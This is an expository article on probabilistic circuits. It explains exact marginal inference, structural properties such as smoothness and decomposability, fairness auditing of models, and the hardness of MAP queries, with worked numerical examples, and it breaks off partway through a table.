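# Probabilistic circuits: exact inference and human readability

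## What is a probabilistic circuit, and why are its answers exact?

A probabilistic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that computes a probability distribution. Its lowest nodes are simple distributions over single variables. Product nodes multiply their inputs, sum nodes take weighted averages of theirs, and the top node outputs the probability of whatever the user entered at the bottom. Computer scientists have studied these networks for more than two decades under several names, the best known being "sum-product network". If the network's structure follows a few rules, it gives exact probabilities even when the user specifies only some of the variables. For example, a circuit over symptoms, test results and diseases can compute the probability of a disease given two symptoms and no test results, without sampling or approximation.

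Some programs learn circuits from data. Others translate a logical formula or an existing probabilistic model into a circuit, which researchers call knowledge compilation. The translation takes some computation, but it is done only once and makes many later questions quick to answer. Learned circuits now have up to millions of nodes. This makes them hard to understand for an auditor, meaning anyone who must judge what a model has learned and whether to rely on it without having built it. An auditor can trust the arithmetic behind such a circuit's answers but may still struggle to understand what is inside it.

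### Why adding up probabilities is expensive

A distribution over several variables assigns a probability to every combination of their values, called a state, and these probabilities add up to one. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion states, and a hundred have about 10^30, which is too many to store in a table or add up one at a time.

Most useful questions still require adding up rows. *Probabilistic Circuits*, by Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck, uses the example of a Los Angeles commuter whose navigation software holds a distribution over the weather, the time of day and whether each street is jammed. The commuter wants the probability that it is raining and Westwood Boulevard is jammed. The question doesn't specify the time or the traffic on other streets, so the answer is the total probability of all states in which it rains and Westwood is jammed. This total is a marginal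 probability. A conditional probability, such as the chance of a jam given rain, is one marginal divided by another.

Computing marginals is #P-hard for Bayesian networks, the classic models in which nodes stand for variables and arrows for direct dependence. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Exact marginals are also intractable in general for variational autoencoders and normalizing flows, two families of neural networks that model data. For this reason, Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, calls probabilistic inference in general a "computational nightmare". An ordinary neural classifier avoids this difficulty by computing only the probability of a label given all the features. Peharz points out that the same network has trouble predicting some of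 the features from the others without the label, because it never learned the joint distribution.

For some distributions, the distributive law offers a way around the problem. Suppose a hundred coins land independently, coin i showing heads with probability p_i and tails with probability q_i. The total over all outcomes is a sum of 2^100 products, but it equals (p_1 + q_1)(p_2 + q_2)…(p_100 + q_100), which takes about two hundred operations to compute. In *Sum-Product Networks*, Poon and Domingos (2011) asked how far the same rearrangement could extend beyond such simple models. They observed that inference in a finished model amounts to searching for a way to regroup a vast sum into a modest number of sums and products, and that there may be no such way. They proposed learning a model that is in the regrouped form from the start.

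### The parts of a circuit

Their paper contains a small circuit over two yes-or-no variables, X1 and X2:

S = 0.5(0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1)(0.3x2 + 0.7x̄2) + 0.2(0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1)(0.2x2 + 0.8x̄2) + 0.3(0.9x1 + 0.1x̄1)(0.2x2 + 0.8x̄2)

The lower-case letters are indicators that the user sets to 1 or 0. Setting x1 to 1 allows X1 = 1, and setting it to 0 rules that value out. The indicator x̄1 does the same for X1 = 0. The numbers describe a mixture of three simple models. The first has weight 0.5, and in it X1 is 1 with probability 0.6 and X2 is independently 1 with probability 0.3. The other two have weights 0.2 and 0.3 and their own probabilities.

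As a graph, the formula has four input nodes, three product nodes and one sum node at the top, the root. The six bracketed factors take only four input nodes because the first two products share 0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1 and the last two share 0.2x2 + 0.8x̄2. Sharing makes a deep circuit much smaller, since whole sub-networks can feed several nodes above them.

*Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) gives the current general definition. A probabilistic circuit is a directed graph with no cycles and a single root. An input node computes a distribution over one variable. The variable need not be yes-or-no, so the distribution could be a bell curve over a patient's temperature. A product node multiplies the values of its children, the nodes directly beneath it. A sum node takes a weighted average of its children's values, using non-negative weights that total one.

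For a circuit's answers to be correct, its wiring must also meet restrictions that are not part of this definition. Most of them concern a node's scope, which is the set of variables the node depends on. The scope of 0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1 is X1, and the scope of the root is X1 and X2.

A circuit is smooth if all children of each sum node have the same scope. The root of the example meets this condition because each of its three products depends on both variables. The sum x1x2 + x̄1 does not, because its first child depends on both variables and its second depends only on X1. Poon and Domingos called this property "completeness", and many papers on sum-product networks still do.

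A circuit is decomposable if the children of each product node have disjoint scopes, meaning they share no variables. The example is decomposable because each product has one factor over X1 and one over X2. The product (0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1)(0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1) is not decomposable because X1 appears in both factors.

Determinism concerns values. A circuit is deterministic, or "selective" in some papers, if for any complete state at most one child of each sum node is non-zero. The root of the example is not deterministic: when X1 and X2 are both 1, its three children have the values 0.18, 0.12 and 0.18. A different circuit represents the same distribution, up to rounding, and is deterministic:

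0.69x1(0.243x2 + 0.757x̄2) + 0.31x̄1(0.265x2 + 0.735x̄2)

In any complete state either x1 or x̄1 is 0, and one of the two branches vanishes with it.

A circuit is structured-decomposable if all its product nodes split their variables according to one fixed tree, called the vtree. A decomposable circuit can fail this condition only if it has at least three variables. For example, one product node might split X1, X2 and X3 into {X1} and {X2, X3}, while another splits them into {X1, X2} and {X3}. Both products are decomposable, but no single vtree allows both splits. *PeTeR* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) states the condition locally, requiring any two product nodes with the same scope to partition it in the same way. In a smooth circuit with one root, this local rule guarantees a vtree, because all products over the full set of variables split it the same way, as do all products over each resulting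 part, down to single variables. A builder can also start with a vtree and construct the circuit from it. *A Quantum Information Theoretic Approach to Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) notes that smoothness, decomposability and structured decomposability then hold by construction.

A circuit only needs to be smooth and decomposable to compute exact marginals. Determinism and structured decomposability make it possible to answer other kinds of question, such as which state is most probable, but they can make the circuit much larger.

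### Four questions to the example

To ask for a marginal, the user sets every indicator compatible with the question to 1 and the rest to 0. If the question doesn't specify a variable's value, the user sets both of that variable's indicators to 1.

| Question | x1 | x̄1 | x2 | x̄2 | Value at the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
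| X2 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| X1 = 1 and X2 = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.168 |

In the second row, every factor for X2 becomes 0.3 + 0.7 or 0.2 + 0.8, both of which equal 1, so the result is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. In the third row, the factors for X1 equal 1 in the same way, so the result is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.25. The fourth row keeps one term from every factor, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.168. The probability that X1 is 1 given that X2 is 1 is therefore 0.168 / 0.25 = 0.672.

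Learning that X2 = 1 therefore lowers the probability that X1 = 1 from 0.69 to 0.672. The variables are dependent, even though every product node in the circuit multiplies them as if they were independent. If they were independent, the last row of the table would be 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.1725. Peharz makes the general point that product nodes express independence between their children, but the mixtures above them usually remove that independence in the model as a whole. An auditor who infers from one product node that the model treats two variables as unrelated will often be wrong.

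Each evaluation crosses every edge of the graph once, so its running time is proportional to the number of edges. A conditional probability takes two evaluations. A question is "tractable" for a circuit if the circuit can answer it exactly in time polynomial in the circuit's size, though the circuit itself may be large. Choi and colleagues add that tractability always depends on both the family of models and the class of questions, and that a family can be tractable for one class and intractable for another.

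### Why one pass gives the right total

Multiplying out the brackets of the example gives a flat expression with one term per state:

0.168x1x2 + 0.522x1x̄2 + 0.082x̄1x2 + 0.228x̄1x̄2

This is the network polynomial of the distribution, an idea from the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche. Setting the indicators for X2 = 1 makes the second and fourth terms zero and leaves 0.168 + 0.082, the total probability of the two states in which X2 = 1. The polynomial can be very long, because with n yes-or-no variables it can have 2^n terms. A circuit is useful if it is a short, factored form of the polynomial that gives the same value for every setting of the indicators.

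Smoothness and decomposability guarantee that the circuit's answers are exact. The proof works upwards from the input nodes, showing that when the indicators are set for some evidence, each node's value equals the sum of its values over all states of its scope that agree with the evidence. The claim holds for an input node such as 0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1. With both indicators on, its value is 0.6 + 0.4, the sum over its two states. With only one on, its value is that of the remaining state.

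Take next a product node with two children, a and b, whose scopes are Y and Z. The total the node ought to return is the sum of a(y) × b(z) over all pairs of states y and z. If Y and Z have no variable in common, every y can go with every z, and the distributive law gives

Σ a(y) × b(z) = (Σ a(y)) × (Σ b(z)).

Because the claim holds one level down, the children already return the two sums on the right. The node only needs to multiply them, as it always does.

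For a sum node with children c1 and c2 and weights w1 and w2, the order of addition does not matter:

Σ (w1c1(x) + w2c2(x)) = w1 Σ c1(x) + w2 Σ c2(x).

All the sums in this line run over the states x of the whole scope. If both children have that scope, they return the sums on the right, and the node only has to combine them as usual. The same argument applies at each level up to the root.

For continuous variables, the same two steps work with integrals instead of sums, as long as each input node can integrate its own distribution. In an example from Choi and colleagues, an input node whose distribution is a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 returns about 0.84 for the probability that the variable is below 1.1, and 1 when the question doesn't restrict the variable. The answers are exact except for rounding errors in computer arithmetic.

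Squaring an input node shows what goes wrong without decomposability. The circuit (0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1)² equals 0.36 at X1 = 1 and 0.16 at X1 = 0, which sum to 0.52. Setting both indicators to 1 should give this sum, but it gives 1. The extra 0.48 comes from the cross term, 0.48x1x̄1, which represents an impossible state where X1 is both 1 and 0. When X1 has a specified value, one indicator is 0 and the term vanishes, so the error appears only when X1 is left unspecified.

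Choi and Darwiche (2017), in *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits*, built their account on this gap between computing a distribution and computing its marginals. One of their circuits is the product of two tables:

(x1 + 2x̄1)(3x1x2 + 4x1x̄2 + 5x̄1x2 + 6x̄1x̄2)

The circuit's values do not add up to one, so they are not probabilities, but the logic is the same. It gives the right value for all four states. The two states with X2 = 1 have values 3 and 10, so the correct total is 13, but the circuit returns 3 × 8 = 24. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) describes such a circuit as one that can look up values but cannot reason about them. A lookup circuit is quick to build from a Bayesian network, which is a set of tables whose product is the distribution. Writing that product as a circuit takes time proportional to the size of the tables. The slow part of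 compilation is finding a decomposable circuit for the same distribution.

Losing smoothness is less serious than losing decomposability. The circuit x1x2 + x̄1 equals 1 at both states in which X1 is 0, so the correct total for X1 = 0 is 2. The circuit returns 1 because x̄1 covers both states but is counted only once. Multiplying x̄1 by (x2 + x̄2) fixes this without changing the circuit's value at any complete state. A program can make the same repair throughout a circuit over discrete variables with only a polynomial increase in size, so Peharz regards smoothness as close to cosmetic. No such polynomial-size repair is available for decomposability.

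A circuit can break these rules and still give correct answers. Poon and Domingos give the example ½x1x2x̄2 + ½x1, which breaks both rules in ways that happen not to affect the result at the root. But Choi and colleagues proved that if a circuit's structure yields correct marginals in one pass for any choice of weights, it must be smooth and decomposable. (Some other method might still compute certain marginals quickly on a circuit that is neither.) An auditor can check both properties with a short program that lists the scope of every node, without trusting the people or software that built the circuit. This check does not show whether the circuit is deterministic.

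A second proof by Choi and Darwiche shows where a given probability comes from. It uses complete subcircuits, each of which starts at the root and keeps one child of every sum node it reaches and all children of every product node, down to the indicators. An expression such as 0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1 counts as a small sum node. Decomposability prevents a subcircuit from containing both x1 and x̄1, and smoothness ensures that it contains a value for every variable, so each subcircuit belongs to exactly one state. The example has twelve subcircuits, three for each state. The three for X1 = 1 and X2 = 1 contribute 0.09, 0.024 and 0.054, which add up to 0.168. The deterministic version has four subcircuits, one for each state. An auditor can in principle itemise any probability in this way, but the number of items can grow exponentially with the number of variables, making the list too long to explain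 much.

### From arithmetic circuits to one common name

Darwiche, at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed these ideas around the turn of the century to speed up inference in Bayesian networks. In *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, he proposed compiling the network into its polynomial and taking the partial derivative with respect to each variable. A large class of questions can then be answered in constant time. In the two-variable example, with the switches set for X2 = 1, the derivative is 0.168 with respect to x1 and 0.082 with respect to x̄1. These are the joint probabilities of X2 = 1 and each value of X1, and a single sweep from the root down to the inputs computes all such derivatives. The circuits that stored the polynomials in factored form were called arithmetic circuits, and they were smooth, decomposable and deterministic.

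Two later changes loosened the tie to Bayesian networks. In 2008, Daniel Lowd and Pedro Domingos learned arithmetic circuits directly from data. In 2011, Poon and Domingos introduced sum-product networks, which dropped determinism, a property not needed to compute marginals. Their rule for product nodes was also looser than decomposability, because it allowed a variable to appear under two children as long as it was not negated under one and plain under the other. París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez (2020), in *Sum-product networks*, report that later authors settled on decomposability because it is easier to understand and suffices in practice. They also note that the first papers presented the models as compact polynomials, while most later ones present them as distributions built from smaller distributions.

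By then similar structures had appeared under other names, including and/or search spaces, cutset networks and probabilistic sentential decision diagrams. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck proposed "probabilistic circuits" as the common name and sorted the family by the structural properties each member satisfies. This helps outsiders considerably, because the queries one can run on a circuit depend mainly on its properties, not on its original name.

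### Answering questions and being readable

The user got each answer in the table above by setting four switches and reading off a number, without needing to understand the circuit. That may be enough for an auditor, or the auditor may want to know what the model has learned without having to guess in advance which questions to ask.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a case from earlier medical research that shows the difference. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. If a circuit had learned the same pattern, an auditor could compute the exact probability of death with and without asthma, but would first have to think of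 checking asthma. In a model that people can read, the auditor could notice the odd association without already suspecting it.

Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from after-the-fact explanation, which extracts further information from a model without necessarily showing how it works. A circuit's answers to queries are after-the-fact explanations. They are better than most in one respect, because they describe the model's distribution exactly.

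The strictest of Lipton's three senses of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take in the entire model at once, or step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A person can do this with the eight-node example but not with a circuit of a million nodes. Lipton observes that a large decision tree can still be quick to follow, because each prediction uses a single path from root to leaf. In most circuits, an evaluation passes through every node. Deterministic circuits are the most like decision trees in this respect, because only one of their subcircuits is non-zero for a complete state.

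The second sense requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree stands for all patients whose blood pressure exceeds some figure. Lipton calls this "decomposability", a different property from the disjoint scopes of product nodes. The third, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for instance whether it provably reaches a unique solution.

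"Readable" is closest to the second sense. A circuit is readable if a person can say what its parts stand for and can predict the model's behaviour from them without running it. This is a lower standard than simulatability, because the person need not hold the whole model in mind or reproduce its figures. But a plausible description of every node is not enough if the person still cannot tell how the model will treat asthmatics. *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2021) sets a similar standard for sum-product networks, requiring variables, structure and parameters that people can interpret. It notes that this is hard to achieve in a network learned by a standard algorithm, because only the leaves concern observed variables, while the sum and product nodes correspond to hidden variables that nobody measured or named.

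París and colleagues point out that independencies are easier to read from a Bayesian network, where each node is a variable, than from a sum-product network, where each node is a probability function. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to what the edges mean. In a Bayesian network they show which variables depend on which, while in a circuit they give the order in which to do the arithmetic.

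Apart from rounding, the two circuits for X1 and X2 give the same answer to every question about the two variables. But a person reading the first would describe a population with three hidden groups, of weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, while a person reading the second would describe a population that divides according to X1, with no hidden groups.

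## Which questions can an auditor put to a circuit and get an exact answer?

Suppose the two-variable circuit describes loan applications, where X1 = 1 means that the bank approved the loan and X2 = 1 means that the applicant lives in district A. An auditor can use the four evaluations already worked out to find that the bank approves 69% of all applications and 67.2% of those from the district. The probability that an applicant lives outside the district and is approved is 0.69 − 0.168 = 0.522. Dividing this by 0.75, the probability of living outside the district, gives an approval rate of 69.6%. The gap of 2.4 percentage points is an exact property of the model, and the auditor can find it without looking at the weights.

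Many other audit questions also come down to marginals, so any smooth and decomposable circuit can answer them, however many nodes it has.

### Questions that come down to marginals

The simplest audit question is how probable a particular bad outcome is. In a circuit over the sensors of a chemical plant, the outcome might be high pressure, a relief valve that is stuck or half open, and a silent alarm. The auditor sets the indicators as before, switching on two for the valve, and evaluates the circuit once to get the probability. Two more evaluations show how that probability changes given some evidence, such as maintenance being under way. The description of the outcome must restrict each variable separately. The probability of an event that ties variables together, such as "more alarms than operators", can be much harder to compute.

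An auditor who wants to study one group at length can build a separate circuit for it. Peharz shows that conditioning on evidence leaves the wiring as it is and changes only the input nodes and the weights. Each weight of a sum node is multiplied by the value that its child returns for the evidence, and the results are rescaled to total one. For district A, the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.15, 0.04 and 0.06, which rescale to 0.6, 0.16 and 0.24. The new circuit covers only applicants from the district:

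0.6(0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1) + 0.16(0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1) + 0.24(0.9x1 + 0.1x̄1)

It returns 0.672 for approval directly. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) uses exact conditioning and sampling to find recourse, meaning changes that would turn a person's unfavourable decision into a favourable one. It models the people who received the favourable outcome with a smooth, decomposable circuit.

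Missing inputs need no special treatment. If a bank must decide before all the documents have arrived, a circuit over the decision and the features gives the probability of approval from what the bank already knows. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, point out that a joint distribution in effect contains a classifier for every subset of the features. With thirty features, an auditor can test any of more than a billion classifiers. Each classifier's answer is the average of the full-information predictions over all possible values of the missing features, weighted by how probable those values are given the known ones.

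Means and covariances take one pass each. The mean at a sum node is the weighted average of its children's means, and a product node simply lists its children's means side by side. For covariances, Peharz treats the children of a sum node as groups in a population. The covariance at the node is the average covariance within the groups plus the covariance between the groups' means. In the loan example the first part is zero, because each product node treats approval and district as independent. The second part is

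0.5(0.6 − 0.69)(0.3 − 0.25) + 0.2(0.6 − 0.69)(0.2 − 0.25) + 0.3(0.9 − 0.69)(0.2 − 0.25) = −0.0045.

All of the dependence between approval and district therefore comes from differences between the circuit's three hidden groups.

Auditors often want the probabilities of all variables at once. With 500 variables, evaluating each one separately would take 500 passes, but one upward pass and the downward pass that computes Darwiche's derivatives are enough. *Backpropagation from KL Projections* (2025) calls the derivative with respect to a node its downward value, which is 1 at the root. Each child of a sum node receives its parent's downward value times the weight on the edge. Each child of a product node receives its parent's downward value times the values of the other children. A node with several parents adds up what it receives.

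With the evidence X2 = 1, the first two products in the loan circuit pass 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the node they share, 0.6x1 + 0.4x̄1, for a total of 0.19. The third product passes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to 0.9x1 + 0.1x̄1. The indicator x1 therefore receives 0.19 × 0.6 + 0.06 × 0.9 = 0.168, the same joint probability as before.

The downward pass also shows the effect of changing one piece of evidence. For an approved applicant from district A, the indicator x̄2 is 0, but the derivative with respect to it is 0.522, the probability that an applicant is approved and comes from outside district A.

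### Fairness: searching for discrimination patterns

A real applicant can disclose or withhold many facts, and a model may treat two groups alike on average while treating some of their members differently. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns*, proposed a test for this. Let d be the favourable decision, x the values of one or more protected attributes, such as sex or race, and y whatever else is known about the person, which may be nothing. The pair x, y is a discrimination pattern if

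|P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)| > δ,

where the auditor chooses the threshold δ. In words, revealing x moves the probability of a favourable decision by more than δ. A model with no such pattern is called δ-fair.

If the district is the protected attribute in the loan example, there are two candidates to check. Revealing that an applicant lives in district A lowers the probability of approval from 0.69 to 0.672, a score of 0.018. Revealing that the applicant lives elsewhere raises it from 0.69 to 0.696, a score of 0.006. The model is therefore fair at δ = 0.02 but not at δ = 0.01.

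Partial information matters because a model can pass a fairness test when none or all of the other features are known, yet fail it when only some are known. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues give an example with one protected attribute and two other features. Revealing the protected attribute changes the decision's probability by at most 0.109 when neither other feature is known and at most 0.167 when both are known, but by up to 0.225 when only one is known.

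The difficulty is the number of candidates. Suppose all features are yes-or-no, with s protected and n unprotected. An unprotected feature can be unknown or have either value in y, which makes three options. A protected feature can also have either value in x, which makes five. Excluding the cases where x is empty leaves 5^s × 3^n − 3^(s+n) candidates. The COMPAS data on reoffending, with four protected features and three unprotected ones, has 14,688 candidates. The Adult data on incomes and the German credit data also have four protected features. Adult has nine unprotected features and about 11 million candidates, and German credit has sixteen and about 23 billion.

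Branch-and-bound search avoids checking most of them. It starts with no facts known and adds one at a time. At each step, it computes the current score and an upper bound on the score that adding more facts could produce. If the bound is no higher than δ, the search drops that branch. If the search ends without finding a pattern, it has proved that none exists. An auditor can also search for the worst pattern. Finding it proves that the model has no patterns at any threshold equal to or above that pattern's score.

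Choi, Farnadi and colleagues applied the search to naive Bayes classifiers, which treat all features as independent once the decision is known. The program can therefore compute the bound quickly by picking the most favourable value of each feature separately. To find the worst pattern, the search visited 0.8% of the candidates on COMPAS, 0.02% on Adult and about one in 13 million on the German data. At δ = 0.1 the COMPAS classifier had 2,695 patterns. Retraining it with constraints against three of them also removed all the others, and accuracy fell from 0.880 to 0.879.

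The worst pattern can matter less than a milder one that affects more people. On COMPAS, the worst pattern scored 0.42 but applied only to married white women over 30 who were on probation and at the pretrial stage, who made up 0.02% of the modelled population. A second ranking also considers how many people a pattern affects. Its top pattern scored 0.19 and applied to married people over 30, who made up 3.33% of the population.

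Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022), in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, extended the search to circuits that do not assume independent features. Their bound compares the highest probability of approval that any further facts could produce after x is revealed with the lowest they could produce without x. It also compares the lowest with x to the highest without x, and keeps the larger difference. Finding these extremes quickly requires a circuit with the decision at its root and one branch each for approval and refusal. Both branches must be deterministic and split their variables in the same way. A program can then maximise the ratio of the two branches' values by working through pairs of nodes, in time at most quadratic in the size of the circuit. Many learned circuits do not qualify because they are not deterministic, but they can still give the score of any single pattern.

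The search saved much less work on circuits. When looking for the worst pattern, it visited about 37% of the candidates on COMPAS and 76% on Adult. On COMPAS it took 24.4 seconds, compared with 40.2 for checking every candidate. One likely reason is that the bound combines a best case and a worst case that may require different further facts, so it can be far above any score that occurs. The circuits also had only 89 nodes for COMPAS and 291 for Adult. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of features, and computing the bound for a circuit of a million nodes could take on the order of 10^12 operations at each step. These experiments therefore don't show that fairness certificates are practical for large circuits.

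They do show why such a search is useful. Selvam and colleagues trained circuits on COMPAS data that an existing method had altered to remove discrimination. One resulting model came within 0.02 of statistical parity (equal rates of favourable decisions across groups), but it still had 659 patterns with scores above 0.05, the highest at 0.225.

A list of hundreds of patterns is hard to read, so Selvam and colleagues also looked for minimal patterns. A minimal pattern remains a pattern whatever facts are added, but stops being one if any fact is removed (leaving at least one protected attribute). A circuit trained on the original COMPAS data had 1,164 patterns at δ = 0.1 but only one minimal pattern. That pattern, revealing that a person under low-to-medium supervision is not married, accounts for 512 of the 1,164.

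If the auditor only wants examples of unfairness, random search is faster. In three seconds on COMPAS, it found 751 patterns above 0.05, while exact search found 347. But random search can't prove that no such patterns exist. Exact search can certify this, but only for the model's own distribution, so the certificate applies to real applicants only as far as that distribution is right.

### Auditing a separate model

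So far the circuit has contained the decision. Often, though, a different model makes the decision, such as a set of decision trees that prices insurance, and the circuit describes only the customers. The auditor then wants the other model's average output over some group of customers. This average is called the model's expected prediction.

The common shortcut for missing features is to replace each one with its average and run the model once. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues show that this gives the right answer for a linear model with independent features but not for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and then converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Suppose the total is 0 or 4 with equal chance, depending on one missing feature. The two predictions are 0.50 and 0.98, so the right answer is their average, 0.74. The shortcut runs the model on the average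 total, 2, and gives 0.88.

Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a set of conditions on the features, so the tree's exact average output is the sum over leaves of the leaf's output times the probability of reaching it. Suppose a bank charges approved applicants $500 in district A and $400 elsewhere, and charges refused applicants nothing. If approved applicants in district A make up 16.8% of all applications and approved applicants elsewhere make up 52.2%, the average fee per application is 0.168 × 500 + 0.522 × 400 = $292.80. If 25% of applications come from district A, the average fee there is 0.168 × 500 / 0.25 = $336. *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees* (Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues, 2020) proves that this method works for any tree and any smooth, decomposable circuit, with one marginal per leaf. It also works for forests that add up the outputs of many trees, because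 the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but not for forests that then pass the sum through an S-shaped curve.

Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions*, found an algorithm for a richer kind of predictor, the regression circuit. This is a deterministic circuit with a number on each edge into a sum node. A complete input activates one child of each sum node it reaches, and the output is the total of the numbers on the active edges. If the regression circuit and the probabilistic circuit share a vtree, the algorithm can work through pairs of nodes, one from each circuit, that have the same scope:

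- For two sum nodes, it takes every pair of children. It adds the pair's expected output to the number on the regression circuit's edge times the probability that the edge is active. It then weights the result by the probabilistic circuit's weight and sums over all pairs.
- For two product nodes, it multiplies the expected output of the left half by the probability that the right half is active, does the same with the halves exchanged, and adds the two results.

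The program stores each result so that it handles every pair only once, which makes the running time at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. A similar recursion gives the average of the squared output, and therefore the variance.

Khosravi, Choi and colleagues demonstrated the method by auditing a model that predicts yearly US health insurance costs. The average prediction was $31,355 for smokers and $8,741 for non-smokers, a gap of $22,614. The gap between women and men was $974. These gaps include the effects of other differences between the groups, such as age. Among women who smoke and have one child, the average was $30,974 in the southeast, with a standard deviation of $11,229, and $27,250 in the southwest, with a standard deviation of $7,717. The dataset contained only four such women in the southeast and three in the southwest, so an auditor working from the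 records alone could have concluded very little. The circuit supplements these few records with what it learned from other customers, and the figures are exact only for the two learned models.

*Tractable Computation of Expected Kernels* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) extended exact averages to kernel support vector regressors, which predict by comparing an input with stored examples. These averages also require circuits with matching structure.

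For several common predictors, however, computing the exact average is intractable. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that it is #P-hard for logistic regression, even when every input is equally likely. The same holds for neural networks built from sigmoid units, since a single such unit is a logistic regression. When every input is equally likely, the features are independent, and a single product node can represent the distribution. That is about the simplest circuit there is, so choosing a different circuit structure does not remove the difficulty in general.

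| Predictor | Circuit over its inputs | Computing the exact average output |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Any smooth, decomposable circuit | Needs only the means of the features |
| Decision tree, or a sum of trees | Any smooth, decomposable circuit | One marginal per leaf |
| Regression circuit | Same vtree | At most proportional to the product of the two sizes |
| Regression circuit | Different vtree | #P-hard |
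| Logistic regression, sigmoid neural network | Even independent features | #P-hard |

Two methods partly avoid this problem. Khosravi, Choi and colleagues approximate the S-shaped curve with a polynomial and compute the polynomial's average exactly. This gives good predictions in their tests, but the answer for the original curve is only approximate. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues train a naive Bayes model that agrees with a given logistic regression on every complete input. The average is then an ordinary conditional probability, which is easy to compute, but the auditor has to accept the naive Bayes model's distribution over the features. This is consistent with the hardness results, which concern arbitrary pairs of predictor and distribution.

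### What exactness adds to sampling

An auditor could also estimate most of these quantities by drawing random cases from the model and counting. This works well for common events, but rare ones require a very large number of draws.

If an event has probability one in a million, the chance of not seeing it in a million random cases is (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 37%. An auditor needs about three million cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating its probability takes far more cases, because the typical relative error after N cases is about 1/√(N × 10^−6). An error of 10% requires 100 million cases, and an error of 1% requires 10 billion. A circuit computes this probability in one evaluation, which takes no longer for rare events than for common ones.

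The difference is larger for conditional questions. To find out by sampling what usually accompanies the rare event, the auditor would have to draw about 100 million cases to get a hundred that contain it. With a circuit, one pass up and one pass down compute the probability of every other variable given the event. Some sampling methods concentrate on rare cases and need fewer draws, but someone has to design them for the specific event, and a poor design can give a badly wrong estimate without warning.

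An auditor also needs an exact answer to show that the model gives an event probability zero, because an event that never appears in the samples may just be rare. Even infrequent sampling errors would add up in a fairness certificate for the Adult data, which covers 11 million comparisons. If they put one in a thousand comparisons on the wrong side of the threshold, about 11,000 would be wrong.

### Knowing what to ask

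Every question so far required the auditor to choose something first, such as the outcome, the evidence or the protected attributes. With a hundred yes-or-no variables, each of which can be true, false or unspecified, there are 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) possible combinations of evidence, which is too many to check one by one, however quick each answer is.

The downward pass helps with the simplest cases. In the pneumonia example, an auditor could set death as the evidence in a circuit and get the probability of every other condition among the patients who died. Comparing these probabilities with those for all patients would show that asthma was less common among the dead, even if the auditor had never thought of asthma. But the misleading pattern might appear only for a combination of three facts, such as asthma in a patient over 60 admitted at night. A hundred yes-or-no variables give about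 1.3 million such combinations, and a person would have to decide which of the many differences mattered. The search for discrimination patterns automates this choice, but only for one kind of question and only after the auditor has named the decision and the protected attributes.

The variables must also mean something to the auditor, as "approved" and "lives in district A" do. A circuit over the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit image can give the exact probability that one pixel is dark given that its neighbour is dark. But if no variable records which digit the image shows, the auditor has no indicator to set for "the digit is a seven".

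## Which questions stay hard or unanswerable on a tractable circuit?

Suppose a safety engineer has a circuit trained on records of shutdowns at a chemical plant and wants to know what the most common shutdown looks like. The engineer needs the most probable assignment of values to all the variables, called the MAP or MPE state. A smooth and decomposable circuit gives the exact probability of any shutdown the engineer describes, but finding the most probable one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any search problem whose solutions are quick to check.

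### A shortcut that can pick the wrong state

Let X1 = 1 mean that the pressure alarm sounded and X2 = 1 mean that the temperature alarm sounded. The circuit's root is a sum node over three components. The names in the table are for convenience, since a learned circuit would not have them.

| Component | Weight | No alarm | Temperature only | Pressure only | Both alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
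| Planned shutdown | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure fault | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cooling fault | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Whole circuit | 1 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.54 |

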